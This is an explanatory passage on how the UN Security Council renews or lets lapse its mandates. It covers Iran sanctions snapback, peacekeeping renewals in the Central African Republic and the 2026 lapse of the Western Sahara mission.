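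Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal in July 2015, solved this in stages. The earlier sanctions would end once the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reported that Iran had taken certain steps. After that, any state that was party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. If the Council did not vote within 30 days of the notice to continue the sanctions relief, the old sanctions would return. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to continue the relief. Diplomats called this mechanism "snapback".

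Sanctions relief continued by default unless a government complained. After a single complaint, relief would end unless the members who wanted to preserve it found nine votes and avoided a veto. Caron had wanted to change the voting rule for a decision by the whole Council. Snapback instead let a single government start the process, and a permanent member that did so could also ensure that it succeeded by vetoing a resolution to continue relief.

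If nobody used the power to restore sanctions within ten years, Resolution 2231 would expire and the old sanctions would be gone for good. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the process on 28 August 2025 (The Algemeiner, *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions*, 2025), about seven weeks before the resolution was due to expire. They accused Iran of breaking the deal. The approaching deadline probably affected their timing, because the process took 30 days and they would have lost their leverage by waiting much longer.

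South Korea, which was president of the Council that month, proposed the draft to continue sanctions relief for Iran. On 19 September, Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it, according to Mishra (2025) in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* lists the same division of votes on a second draft to extend the relief, which failed a week later. Three permanent members voted no each time, but their vetoes made no difference because neither draft came close to the nine votes it needed.

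The default, however, mattered a great deal. If relief had continued unless the Council voted to restore the sanctions, the nine members who opposed relief would have had just enough votes to restore them, but Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution. A veto would have left Iran free of UN sanctions without any government changing its views.

Snapback did not settle the matter in practice. Russia and China maintain that the deal had already removed all UN measures against Iran. The returning sanctions had no end date, but the mandate of the expert panel that monitored them was due to expire on 26 September 2026. Russia and China vetoed its renewal nine days earlier. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports 11 votes in favour and two abstentions. Russia argued that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that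 the Council no longer had a basis for discussing the subject.

Western members consider the Iranian sanctions to be in force, but, like the North Korean ones, they lack independent UN monitors, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. A default rule can decide the legal position without a vote, but governments still have to enforce the sanctions, and Russia and China reject those on Iran altogether.

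### Who holds the renewal?

In all of these cases the members of the Security Council decided on renewal. By contrast, United States President Donald Trump chairs the Board of Peace, an international organisation whose 2026 charter reportedly lets the chairman, rather than the member states, renew the Board itself.

The chairman also controls other renewals. According to Mooflife's *Establishment of the “Board of Peace”*, a summary of the charter, member states serve terms of up to three years, which the chairman can renew. Decisions need a majority of the member states and the chairman's approval. Republic World's *What is Trump's 'Board of Peace' And How Will It Be Governed* describes an executive board whose members serve two-year terms, renewable at the chairman's discretion. The chairman alone can create, change or dissolve the Board's subsidiary bodies. The Garrison Center's *Donald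 Trump's Board of Piece (of the Action)*, an opinion piece that quotes the charter, adds that the chairman invites the member states and chooses the next chairman.

End dates usually help members control a body, but on the Board of Peace they give the chairman power over the members. Member states serve three-year terms that the chairman can renew, so a government that wants another term has a reason to avoid annoying the chairman. States that pay more than $1 billion in cash in the first year are exempt from the limit and avoid this dependence, but most governments cannot afford that.

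Resolution 2803, which the Security Council adopted in November 2025, sets a separate end date for the Board's work in Gaza, authorising it until 31 December 2027. Until then, the United States can veto any attempt to withdraw the authority (a "reverse veto"). After that date the authority needs a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Without one, the chairman could still keep the Board in existence, but it would no longer have the Council's authorisation for Gaza.

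### Ways to soften the effect

Members who want regular renewals without giving so much power to one government could let a majority renew the mandate. In the earlier example, this raised the body's strength from 2 to 8 because the government that wanted 1 could no longer block the draft. No member has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which has created peacekeeping missions, including the first UN Emergency Force, which it placed between Egyptian and Israeli forces in 1956. The Assembly cannot impose binding sanctions, though, so this route suits missions that the host government accepts.

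Removing the veto from the Security Council's own renewals would be much harder. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) explains that abolishing the veto would require a UN Charter amendment ratified by all five permanent members. The veto was also a condition of their joining. At the founding conference in 1945, US senator Tom Connally told delegates who opposed it that they could go home and report that they had torn up the Charter, and then he tore up a copy. A new body would face the same difficulty if it needed powerful states that would not join without a veto.

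Caron's remedy would leave the veto in place when the Council creates a measure and weaken it when the Council ends one. For example, any permanent member could block new sanctions, but twelve of the fifteen members could lift existing ones over a permanent member's objection. Galbraith cites the legal scholar Danesh Sarooshi, who objects that the founders always intended the permanent members to have a veto over the decision that a threat to peace has ended. The Council's practice has been more flexible. All fifteen members supported Resolution 2231, and none questioned the legality of snapback at the time.

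Another option is to let an official decide. In 1995 the Council decided that its arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia would end in stages after the secretary-general reported to it. In 1999 it decided that its sanctions on the Taliban would end once the secretary-general reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden. Galbraith observes that a condition this strict gives the official little bargaining power and that a looser one gives more. A strict condition can also become impossible to meet, as this one did when bin Laden died in 2011, although by then the Council had changed those sanctions in other ways.

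A neutral fallback, between closing the body and continuing it in full, would reduce the power of both sides. Oregon did something similar with school budgets from 1987 to 1990, when a district whose voters rejected a budget could still spend at least as much as in the previous year, without adjusting for inflation. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is good evidence that the fallback affects the bargain, though school elections have no vetoes and Oregon's voters could not ask for concessions in return for their votes.

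For an international body, the fallback might be to continue with a smaller budget and only its most important tasks. Suppose this put its strength at 4 in the earlier example. The government whose ideal is 1 could no longer threaten to close the body, and the government whose ideal is 8 could no longer keep it at full strength by refusing to negotiate. But each could still veto any move in the other's direction, so the body would stay at 4 until one of them changed its mind. The members would also have to agree on the fallback when they created the body, and a government that expected deadlock would bargain over it as hard as over the mandate.

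## How does the Security Council renew a peacekeeping mission?

Most renewals involve no veto and get little publicity. The Security Council may adopt as many as twenty in a year, and diplomats follow a routine that starts about three weeks before a mandate ends. The UN mission in the Central African Republic, known by its French acronym MINUSCA, is a useful example because the United States spent two years trying to shrink it. The UN sent the mission in 2014, a year after a mostly Muslim rebel coalition overthrew the president. Fighting between the rebels and mostly Christian militias had led to massacres.

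### The secretary-general's report

A renewal usually begins when the secretary-general sends Council members a report, about 21 days before the mandate ends. Security Council Report notes that the ten elected (non-permanent) members depend most on this document, and many of them have few diplomats in the countries under discussion. About a week later, the head of the mission or another UN official presents the report to the Council. Until sometime in the 1990s, the Council simply endorsed the secretary-general's proposals, but members now negotiate the mandate themselves.

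In 2017, at the initiative of the United States, the Council also began to request independent strategic reviews of whether a mission's whole approach is working. The review teams often have a leader from outside the UN and a "red team" of outside experts who challenge their assumptions. However, most reviews are meant to advise the secretary-general, and the Council often sees only a summary and some of the recommendations. Governments have also pressured UN staff over the conclusions of the reviews and the regular reports.

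In *Managing Peace Operations*, a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Chen (2025) argues that UN departments censor themselves to protect their reputations. Their own reviews therefore tend to recommend small improvements or action by member states, and rarely criticise how the departments work. This weakens members' control over a mission, because much of their evidence comes from the organisation they are judging.

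### The penholder's draft

France is the penholder for the Central African Republic. Before drafting the 2025 renewal, it sent a delegation to the capital, Bangui, to consult the government (Security Council Report, *Central African Republic*, 2025). President Faustin-Archange Touadéra also wrote to the Council to warn about budget cuts and ask that the mission keep its main components.

France circulated its first draft on 29 October, 17 days before the mandate was due to end. The draft would extend the mission for a year and keep the same priority tasks and ceiling (maximum authorised size) of 14,400 soldiers and 3,020 police. The United States wanted a six-month extension and a lower ceiling. Every other member supported a full year and opposed a lower ceiling, partly because they thought it would send the wrong signal to armed groups.

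After two rounds of talks, France put a revised draft under a "silence procedure", under which members accept a text unless one objects by a set time. China objected at the request of the Central African government, which wanted the resolution to acknowledge its efforts to implement a 35% quota for women in decision-making bodies. France revised the text and tried again. The United States then objected that the ceiling was still too high, and Russia asked for changes to a passage about disarmed fighters.

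Host governments have no formal role in drafting the resolution, but this government got its amendment because China was willing to object on its behalf. A government without an ally on the Council would have had more difficulty getting the change.

The penholder has an advantage throughout because the other members mostly respond to its draft. It also usually has long-standing ties to the country and sends its own diplomats to visit the mission. Security Council Report adds that penholders can be reluctant to acknowledge bad news from countries in their sphere of influence. In 2018 Côte d'Ivoire and the Netherlands proposed a resolution on how the Council should write mandates. The United States opposed it, arguing that it would limit penholders' freedom, and the proposal stalled.

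About 12 days before a mandate ends, Council members also meet the countries that contribute soldiers and police. In the 1990s these meetings took place only a few days before the vote, too late to change much. Although the meetings are now earlier, contributors still complain that they have little influence and that the talks are largely a formality, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2018). Some Council members reply that contributors come unprepared to discuss substance.

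The complaint matters because governments that ask for difficult tasks often leave them to other countries' soldiers. *Mandate complexity and United Nations peacekeeping contributions* finds that democracies support peacekeeping but resist contributing much to the ambitious missions they have often promoted.

### Two votes on one mission

On 13 November 2025, two days before MINUSCA's mandate expired, the Council renewed it for a full year. Fourteen members voted in favour and the United States abstained. France had lowered the ceiling to 14,046 soldiers and 2,999 police, the numbers already in the Central African Republic. The United States therefore won a reduction, but no personnel had to leave.

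The Council also asked the secretary-general to report by 15 September 2026 on whether the mission could hand some tasks to the government, and on how it would close its electoral division after the country's elections. The United States had wanted another strategic review. Other members answered that the UN had reviewed the mission in 2024 and that the Council now needed a plan. At the vote, the American representative said a six-month mandate would have given the Council a clearer picture. Russia's delegate welcomed the support for the mission despite "one country's attempt to change the parameters", according to the United Nations' *10041st Meeting (PM)*.

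Africa Intelligence's *UN report outlines scenario for withdrawal of MINUSCA* (2026) notes that by September 2026 the UN had set out how MINUSCA might transfer some of its responsibilities, although the government of the Central African Republic lacked the money and staff to take them on. The head of the mission, Valentine Rugwabiza, presented the secretary-general's regular report on 20 October. She told the Council that the country's progress was real but still fragile, according to MINUSCA's *La République centrafricaine poursuit ses progrès* (2026).

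On 12 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2836, which extends the mandate to 15 November 2027. The United States voted in favour this time. allAfrica's *Centrafrique* (2026) reports that it praised the lower military ceiling and the removal of electoral tasks, and said the mission should be a model for other missions preparing to leave. Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026) lists the new limits for soldiers and police and a cut in prison officers from 108 to 40.

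| | Vote in November 2025 | Vote in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military ceiling before the vote | 14,400 | 14,046 |
| Military ceiling after the vote | 14,046 | 12,000 |
| Soldiers in the country at the time | 14,046 | About 10,000 |
| Police ceiling after the vote | 2,999 | 2,265 |

The United States won much of the argument a year after losing most of it in 2025. By then the elections had ended, so the electoral tasks had little purpose, and members had the handover report they had agreed on as a compromise. A government that keeps pressing for a change gets a new chance at every renewal and can use one renewal to prepare for the next.

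Resolution 2836 may have given the United States less than it wanted, since it sets no date for the mission to leave and makes the pace of the handover depend on conditions in the country. The Central African representative accepted that a better-targeted mission could be more effective, but warned against leaving people who still needed protection.

### Paying for the mandate

The number of soldiers fell by about 4,000 between the two votes, although the Council had authorised 14,046 throughout. This was probably in large part because the UN was short of cash. By late 2025 the mission was already cutting its spending by 15%. The new ceiling of 12,000 was about 2,000 above the number of soldiers left, so budget cuts had reduced the force further than the Council did.

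The General Assembly's separate budget talks start with a proposal from the secretary-general. An advisory committee examines it and recommends changes, and the Assembly's Fifth Committee negotiates the final budget. In 2018 it gave the mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo $1.11 billion, $38.8 million less than the secretary-general had proposed and $32 million less than the advisory committee had recommended. The mission's head, Leila Zerrougui, told the Security Council that its resources were shrinking while its mandate stayed the same.

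Some governments use the budget to undo what they accepted in the Council months earlier. Security Council Report describes how Russia and China let passages on human rights and the protection of women stay in mandates, then led efforts in the Fifth Committee to cut the staff who would do this work. The budget talks attract less press attention.

The Council also adds tasks without adding money. In December 2018 it told MINUSCA to provide some logistical support to the national army, using resources that the Assembly had already approved. According to Chen, a mission may struggle to adapt because it needs a decision by the Assembly to create, move or change even a single post. The Assembly is also more generous when a mission is new, so planners have a reason to request all the posts they might ever need at the start.

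### How long a renewal lasts

The Council usually renews a peacekeeping mission for a year. It chose six months for Western Sahara and Abyei to put pressure on the parties. The United States proposed six months for the Central African Republic so that the Council could review the mission after the elections.

A short term creates problems for the mission whether or not it helps the peace talks. Security Council Report found that six-month mandates made planning and administration harder, left staff feeling insecure and made it difficult to recruit. These problems do not directly affect the parties to the conflict, whom the short term is supposed to influence.

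The Council can also adopt a technical rollover when it runs out of time. In November 2018 France allowed 13 days to negotiate MINUSCA's renewal, but members still disagreed about references to the International Criminal Court and about rival efforts to mediate between the government and armed groups. They extended the old mandate by a month and adopted the new one on 13 December, with China and Russia abstaining. The rollover prevented a lapse, but the mission worked for another month under instructions the Council was trying to change.

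On 29 September 2026, the Council extended the mandate of the Gang Suppression Force in Haiti for six months. The force succeeded an earlier multinational mission and can arrest and detain people. The Council authorises it and the UN provides supplies and transport, but it is not a UN peacekeeping mission. Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026) records twelve votes in favour of Resolution 2829, with China, Russia and Pakistan abstaining.

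The short term lets the Council examine early on how the force uses its powers of arrest. It also means the force's supporters have to win nine votes again by 31 March 2027, and that China or Russia could veto the next extension.

### Narrower tasks and a new review

The Council can narrow a mandate when it renews it, and it can also add tasks to a mission already under way. The UN mission in Colombia verifies parts of the 2016 peace agreement between the government and the rebel group FARC. The Council set it up in 2017 to check on the return of former fighters to civilian life and on the safety of people and communities. The Council later added the monitoring of land reform and of the agreement's provisions on ethnic groups.

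In October 2026 the Council adopted Resolution 2833, which extends the mission to 31 October 2027 but drops the tasks added to its original mandate, according to Xinhua's *Security Council renews mandate of UN Verification Mission in Colombia* (2026). The Council voted one day before the old mandate was due to expire, so a permanent member that vetoed the text to keep the added tasks would have risked losing the original ones too.

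Members who are unsure what to change can use a renewal to ask for more information. On 15 June 2026 the Council unanimously extended the UN mission in Afghanistan to 17 June 2027 and asked the secretary-general for a strategic review by 31 March 2027. That gives members eleven weeks to read the review before the mandate ends, far longer than they usually have with the secretary-general's regular report.

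According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews mandate of Afghanistan mission* (2026), the review is meant to help the mission carry out its mandate, remove duplication, improve coordination with the rest of the UN and address obstacles to its work. These aims concern how to run the mission, and the Council did not ask the reviewers to start with whether Afghanistan still needs it.

The missions in Colombia and Afghanistan are "special political missions", which the UN funds and manages separately from peacekeeping operations. The Council renews their mandates through much the same process, but it asks for fewer written reports and sometimes relies on a briefing by a senior official.

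### Why mandates grow

*Decorating the "Christmas Tree"* (Oksamytna and Lundgren, 2021) contrasts the one-paragraph mandate with which the UN force in Cyprus began in 1964 with the fourteen-page mandate for the Central African Republic. UN diplomats call a mandate a "Christmas tree" when everyone has added a task to it. Principal-agent theory suggests that UN staff may be behind the growth, because more tasks can justify more posts and a larger budget.

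Oksamytna and Lundgren studied the original mandates of nineteen missions that the Council created between 1998 and 2014. They compared the tasks that the secretariat, the UN's staff, recommended before each mission began with the tasks in the Council's resolution. The staff recommended 238 tasks in total. The Council accepted 212, rejected 26 and added 24 of its own, so the final mandates contained 236 tasks.

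The Council and the staff had somewhat different priorities. Peacebuilding tasks, such as reforming the courts, can be slow and expensive, and the Council rejected 12% of those the staff recommended, compared with only 6% of traditional peacekeeping tasks. Members were also warier of the staff's new ideas, accepting 77% of tasks that had never appeared in a mandate before and about 90% of familiar ones. Yet seven of the 24 tasks that the Council itself added were new. Oksamytna and Lundgren conclude that members want to control the direction of expansion but do not necessarily object to it.

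As penholder, the United States, which pays more than a quarter of the cost of peacekeeping, was more likely than France to remove recommended tasks and less likely to add others. Its later behaviour over MINUSCA fits this pattern.

The figures do not show who was in charge, because UN staff may leave out tasks that they expect the Council to reject, and powerful members can press them privately before a report comes out. Either would make the two lists more alike than what the two sides actually wanted. The Center on International Cooperation's earlier report, *A New Vision for Peace Operations* (2024), argues that peace operations mainly reflect the secretariat's priorities. The 24 tasks that the Council added are hard to reconcile with that claim, though the 212 it accepted fit it better.

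Oksamytna and Lundgren had to leave renewals out of their study because, when the staff do not mention an existing task before a renewal, nobody can tell whether they want it to end or take it for granted. According to Security Council Report's 2019 study, drafters usually begin with the previous resolution. Members keep the wording they have already agreed on, because reopening it could start an argument, and add paragraphs without deleting the ones that no longer matter. Chen adds that elected members often choose a cause for their two years on the Council and press for every mandate to include it.

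A mandate can grow long even if every addition is reasonable. A mission that starts with 13 tasks and gains two at each annual renewal has 33 after ten years, although nobody proposed a mandate that long. The Council has tried to deal with this by setting priorities among tasks. At the end of 2018, eight of the seventeen peace operations with regular renewals had some order of priority, but critics objected that most of the lower-priority tasks stayed in the mandates.

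Mandates also vary in how much freedom they leave the mission. *The Politics of Peacekeeping* (Allen and Yuen, 2014) compared missions in different war-torn countries to test whether this freedom depends on what each conflict requires or on what powerful states want. It found that powerful states do constrain the UN's staff, whose independence varied with the permanent members' interests in a conflict and with the differences among those members. A detailed mandate may therefore be a deliberate means of control, and not just the result of careless copying.

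### Answerable to whom, and for what?

A peacekeeping mission answers to the Security Council for carrying out the tasks in its mandate. The Council has the three powers that Grant and Keohane consider necessary for accountability. It sets the standard when it writes the mandate, judges the mission when the head of mission reports to it, and can impose a sanction by changing the mandate or letting it lapse.

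The weakest part of the renewal process is the Council's judgement of a mission's progress. Most missions have developed benchmarks, such as targets for disarmament or police training, and the Council has endorsed many of them. Security Council Report found that members do not use these benchmarks consistently to measure progress, and that when a mission leaves ultimately depends on politics and money. A mission can meet its targets and still have to cut troops, as MINUSCA did when it ran short of cash.

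The Council also has little control over the national units that do much of the work. Soldiers and police account for nearly half of peacekeeping budgets, and their governments often restrict what they may do. Chen reports that the UN has sometimes learned of these restrictions only after a unit arrived. A battalion may have the right equipment and orders from its UN commander to join an operation, but instructions from its own government not to.

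The UN's payments to contributing countries add to the problem. The UN reimburses them every month for the equipment they bring, but only if the equipment works. A unit that drives its vehicles on bad roads risks breaking them and losing the payment, so it can earn more by leaving them parked. The payment is also based on a standard value for each type of equipment, regardless of age, which rewards countries for sending old vehicles.

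A vote on a mission's whole mandate is a poor way to correct one battalion that stays in its base, because the Council would also have to threaten all the units that are doing their jobs. In 2013 the General Assembly approved a bonus for units that performed well under high risk. According to Chen, missions have not requested it for several years, probably because their commanders do not know it exists.

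The people a mission serves have much less power over it. On 30 June 2026, Central African armed groups, supported by Sudanese fighters, seized Am Dafock, a town on the border with Sudan. The attack killed 29 people, and about 17,500 residents fled to the area around a MINUSCA base. These residents had no formal part in the November renewal, though they had more at stake in it than most governments on the Council.

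Charities and campaign groups can publish reports, write to the Council or meet its members. Otherwise residents depend on their government to speak for them. In this case the government warned against a hasty withdrawal, and many residents probably agreed. But in some countries forces linked to the government are among those attacking civilians, and such a government may want the mission to be weaker or to focus on other problems.

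Consulting the host government more closely does not necessarily make a mission more accountable to the population. During a strategic review in Mali, UN staff invited the government to set out its own priorities for the mission. The International Peace Institute's *Prioritization and Sequencing Lessons Learned* (2023) warns that such invitations can deepen the division between a mission and its host, because the host's preferences may be incompatible with the principles of UN peacekeeping.

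The Council can cut a mission to hold it responsible for failing to protect civilians, but the same civilians may then lose what protection they have.

### Attention and routine

Penholders defend tight deadlines by arguing that negotiations would never end without a date by which the Council must act. MINUSCA's case partly supports this argument. Because the mission's end date was approaching, the president of the Central African Republic wrote to the Council, fifteen governments had to take a position, and the United States had a reason to keep asking when the mission would hand over its work.

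Missions with open-ended mandates tend to get less attention from the Council. It holds no meetings with troop contributors for any of them, and the military observers in Kashmir and the Middle East do not report to it regularly. The lack of an end date may not be the cause, because these two observer missions are also small and old. The Council receives regular briefings on the mission in Kosovo, which has no end date either.

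The deadline pushes members to act but leaves them little time to think. Negotiations last about ten days on average. Fairly junior diplomats conduct most of them, often by email, while trying to collect comments from their foreign and defence ministries and from embassies near the mission. Ambassadors rarely take part unless the talks stall. Once the Council has voted, its members turn to the next urgent subject.

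Open disagreement is rare. Security Council Report lists only fifteen renewals and similar decisions between 2010 and 2018 that were not unanimous, and the United States drafted thirteen of them. Members who did not vote in favour often complained about both the substance and how the penholder had run the negotiations. In the Cyprus cases, the only members that did not vote in favour were Azerbaijan, Pakistan and Turkey. MINUSCA (2026) described its unanimous renewal as a sign of the Council's renewed confidence, although the same resolution cut the mission's personnel ceiling.

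The Council nearly always reviews a mandate when it is about to end, whatever has happened in the meantime, so the review can come at the wrong time. Members are often reluctant to reopen a text between renewals, although the Council changed the South Sudan mission's mandate early when the situation there deteriorated in December 2013.

When a mission has an end date, the Council is very likely to meet and vote, but much less likely to reconsider what the mission is for. It did reconsider part of MINUSCA's work in 2026, after ordering a report a year earlier and waiting for the elections to finish. Security Council Report recommends that senior diplomats discuss a mission's objectives before drafting starts, and that the Council plan beyond the next renewal. In 2012, for example, the Council endorsed a three-year plan for withdrawing troops from Liberia, following an assessment earlier that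 year.

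## What happens when a renewal fails?

The mandate of MINURSO, the UN mission in Western Sahara, lapsed on 31 October 2026, after 35 years. The day before, the Security Council had voted on two draft resolutions that would each have kept a UN mission in the territory, but neither passed. MINURSO began to close on 1 November.

### A referendum that never took place

Western Sahara is a desert territory on Africa's Atlantic coast with rich fisheries and minerals. It was a Spanish colony until the mid-1970s. Morocco claims the territory and controls most of it. The Polisario Front, which Algeria supports, wants an independent state there for the indigenous Sahrawi people. Morocco and Polisario fought until the UN brokered a ceasefire in 1991. The Council then sent MINURSO to monitor the ceasefire and prepare a referendum on independence or integration with Morocco.

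The referendum never took place because the two sides could not agree on who was entitled to vote. In 2007 Morocco proposed autonomy instead, under which the Sahrawis would manage their internal affairs and Morocco would represent them abroad. Polisario still wants a referendum with independence as an option. The ceasefire collapsed in 2020, and low-level fighting has continued since.

A critic could therefore argue that MINURSO had neither a referendum to prepare nor a ceasefire to monitor. Security Council Report's *Western Sahara* (2026) describes the mission's limited ability to carry out its mandate as an ongoing problem and attributes it to the length of the conflict and the parties' refusal to compromise. Gaston argues in *Beyond the Veto*, a commentary for the United Nations University, that the mission's monitoring and its contacts with both sides remained important, particularly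 after the ceasefire broke down.

### The renewal of October 2025

The United States is the penholder for Western Sahara and recognised Moroccan sovereignty there in December 2020. Its first draft in October 2025 would have renewed the mission for only three months, according to Security Council Report's *Western Sahara* (2025). In that time the parties were to reach a final settlement based on Morocco's autonomy plan. The secretary-general would also recommend how to transform or close the mission. The United States apparently hoped the short term would push the parties into a deal.

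Several members wanted a longer extension and thought the text favoured Morocco. The United States lengthened its proposed extension to six months and then, after Algeria objected under the silence procedure, to the full year the secretary-general had recommended. It also softened the wording. An early draft affirmed that autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty was "the most feasible solution", while the final one recognised only that autonomy "could represent a most feasible outcome". But Morocco's plan remained the basis for negotiations, and the text left out a rival proposal under which Polisario would accept something like autonomy if the Sahrawis chose it in a referendum that also offered independence.

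Eleven members voted for Resolution 2797 on 31 October 2025. China, Pakistan and Russia abstained, and Algeria did not take part. Russia's delegate called the text unbalanced but said Russia had "decided not to block" it, to give the peace process another chance, according to the United Nations' *With 11 Members Voting in Favour, 3 Abstaining, Security Council Adopts Resolution* (2025). Russia's decision kept the mission going but weakened its own position for the following year, because the next negotiation would begin with Morocco's plan already in the text.

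The Council also asked the secretary-general for a strategic review of the mission's future mandate within six months. *UN Security Council Enters Critical Phase in MINURSO Mandate Review* (Daoudi, 2026) reports that members discussed the mandate in a closed session around the end of April. In February the United States had brought Morocco, Polisario, Algeria and Mauritania together for talks in Madrid and then Washington, the first time all four had met in person since 2019. The talks had produced no public result by the time Security Council Report previewed the April session.

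The review had little chance of preventing the deadlock that followed. A review can help members decide how many observers a mission needs, but here they disagreed about who should govern the territory.

### Two drafts and no resolution

The American draft of October 2026 would have made Morocco's plan the only basis for negotiations. It also would have removed the word "referendum" from the mission's name, making it MINUSO, and provided for a smaller military component.

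Accounts of its timetable differ. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, reports that the peacekeeping mission would have ended on 30 April 2027 and that a new political mission would have replaced it. *US and Russia veto competing Western Sahara resolutions, leaving MINURSO’s future uncertain*, by Western Sahara Resource Watch, which campaigns on behalf of the Sahrawis, gives 31 October 2027 as the new end date, and Gaston also describes a one-year extension. Both could be right if the peacekeeping part was to end in April and the renamed mission in October. On either account, a UN mission would have stayed in Western Sahara for at least another six months.

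Russia's much shorter draft would have renewed MINURSO until 31 October 2027 with the same name and structure. It supported further negotiations, including the American efforts, but did not mention Morocco's plan. Russia presented this as a simple renewal, but for governments that had voted for the 2025 wording, it would have been a step back.

| | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
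| American draft | 11 | 1 (Russia) | 3 |
| Russian draft | 3 | 1 (United States) | 11 |

The American draft had two more votes than it needed and failed only because Russia vetoed it. The Russian draft fell six votes short of the required nine, so the American vote against it was not a veto, although some reports, including allAfrica's *U.S. and Russia Block Competing UN Resolutions On Western Sahara* (2026), call it one. A permanent member's "no" is a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed. Lederer points out that the United States did not have to use its veto, and Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) also attributes the defeat to the lack of nine votes.

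If six more members had voted for the Russian draft, the United States would have had to either accept an unchanged mission or close it with its own veto. According to allAfrica, the countries that had supported the American draft abstained on the Russian one, so the United States never faced that choice.

Together, the two votes imply that fourteen of the fifteen members voted for some form of continued mission, eleven for the American version and three others for the Russian one. The mission lapsed because no single version could win nine votes and avoid a veto.

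In the agenda-setter model, the United States asked for more than Russia would concede to prevent a lapse. The United States may have expected another Russian abstention, like the one in 2025. It may also have been fairly comfortable with a lapse, since Morocco was. The votes are consistent with either explanation.

If MINURSO's mandate had been open-ended, the same two votes would have left the mission in place on its 2025 terms. That outcome is fairly close to what Russia wanted, and Morocco and the United States would have needed Russia's consent to change it. Because the mandate had an end date, the mission would close without a renewal, which suited Morocco much better.

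A technical rollover could have given members more time, and Western Sahara Resource Watch mentions a shorter extension as one possible way forward. Newsroom America's *UK Urges Security Council to Salvage Western Sahara Mission* (2026) reports that the British ambassador, speaking after both drafts had failed, urged the members that had not supported the American text to find a solution based on it. The Council had one day left and agreed on neither a short extension nor a solution based on the American text. A one-month rollover had worked for the Central African mission in 2018, when members disagreed about a few passages. A month would probably have changed little for Western Sahara, because neither side was close to accepting the other's view of the settlement.

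### Closing the mission

Russia's ambassador blamed the mission's end on the members that had opposed the Russian draft, and France's representative blamed "Russia's obstruction". Secretary-General António Guterres warned that fighting could escalate and called for restraint, allAfrica's *UN Confirms Start of Process to Wind Up Western Sahara Mission* (2026) reports.

Morocco's royal palace welcomed the lapse. It argued that the mission had failed to monitor the ceasefire and that the Council should take Western Sahara off its agenda. Polisario and Algeria thanked Russia for vetoing the American draft but regretted that the mission had lost its mandate. They had wanted the mission to continue unchanged, as Russia had proposed. Polisario avoided a resolution that would have endorsed Moroccan sovereignty, but it lost the UN observers on both sides of the front line.

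If Lederer's account of the American draft is right, the peacekeeping operation would have ended in April 2027 anyway, so Russia's veto may have shortened it by only six months. The veto stopped the Council from endorsing Morocco's position more strongly, but it also prevented the creation of the political mission that was supposed to follow.

MINURSO was small for a UN peacekeeping mission, with a budget of about $62 million for 2026–27. The Associated Press's *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires* (2026) reports that closing it requires the UN to send home about 160 military observers, release about 180 civilian and affiliated staff, and close about 13 facilities. Alexander Ivanko, who had led the mission, took charge of its liquidation and set a target of finishing by 31 January 2027. The first five observers left on 16 November, according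 to The North Africa Post's *MINURSO to complete exit by January 31, official* (2026). The last steps will be to lower the UN flag, close the remaining sites and hand the keys to the Moroccan authorities.

By 3 December, 41 peacekeepers had gone home. Another 30 observers had just left the five sites east of the berm, a long sand wall between Moroccan-controlled and Polisario-held land. The North Africa Post's *Sahara* (2026) quotes the UN spokesman as saying that their departure ended the UN's presence on the eastern side. Observers at the four western sites were due to leave in the following weeks.

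Under a rule it adopted in 2022, the General Assembly holds a debate after every veto, and it discussed this one on 10 and 11 November. García (2026) reports in *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias* that many delegations were worried about the end of the mission. Latvia said its vote for the American draft did not mean it recognised Moroccan sovereignty. The Assembly made no new decision about the territory during the debate.

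Gaston argues that the Assembly could go beyond debate and use its own authority to preserve some of the mission's work. *La ONU pierde su capacidad de vigilancia en los territorios liberados* (2026), an article on the pro-Sahrawi website No te olvides del Sahara Occidental, points to Algerian diplomacy and proposals in the Swedish parliament as possible ways to keep some international monitoring. At the beginning of December these were still only ideas. Guterres's envoy, Staffan de Mistura, remained available for talks, but he would soon have no observers to report on events along the berm.

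### Chemical attacks in Syria

The Council had voted on two rival renewals before, in a 2017 dispute over Syria. Two years earlier it had unanimously created a team, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war. The UN ran the team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. The investigators attributed four attacks to the Syrian government, including a sarin attack that killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and two to the Islamic State group.

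Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators delivered their report on Khan Shaykhun. Russia argued that members should read the report before voting, and after reading it, rejected the report's methods and conclusions.

On 16 November Russia vetoed an American draft to renew the team's mandate, which had eleven votes in favour. A rival text, which Russia had written and Bolivia put to the vote, would have renewed the mandate but reopened the Khan Shaykhun investigation. It received four votes. Japan then proposed extending the mandate unchanged for 30 days. Twelve members voted for this on 17 November, but Russia vetoed it.

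As in Western Sahara, each side had offered to continue the body on terms the other rejected. In Syria, however, they were fighting over the body's own work. Russia could hardly accept investigators who kept finding its ally guilty, and the Western members saw no point in keeping the body if it had to reopen its findings whenever Russia objected.

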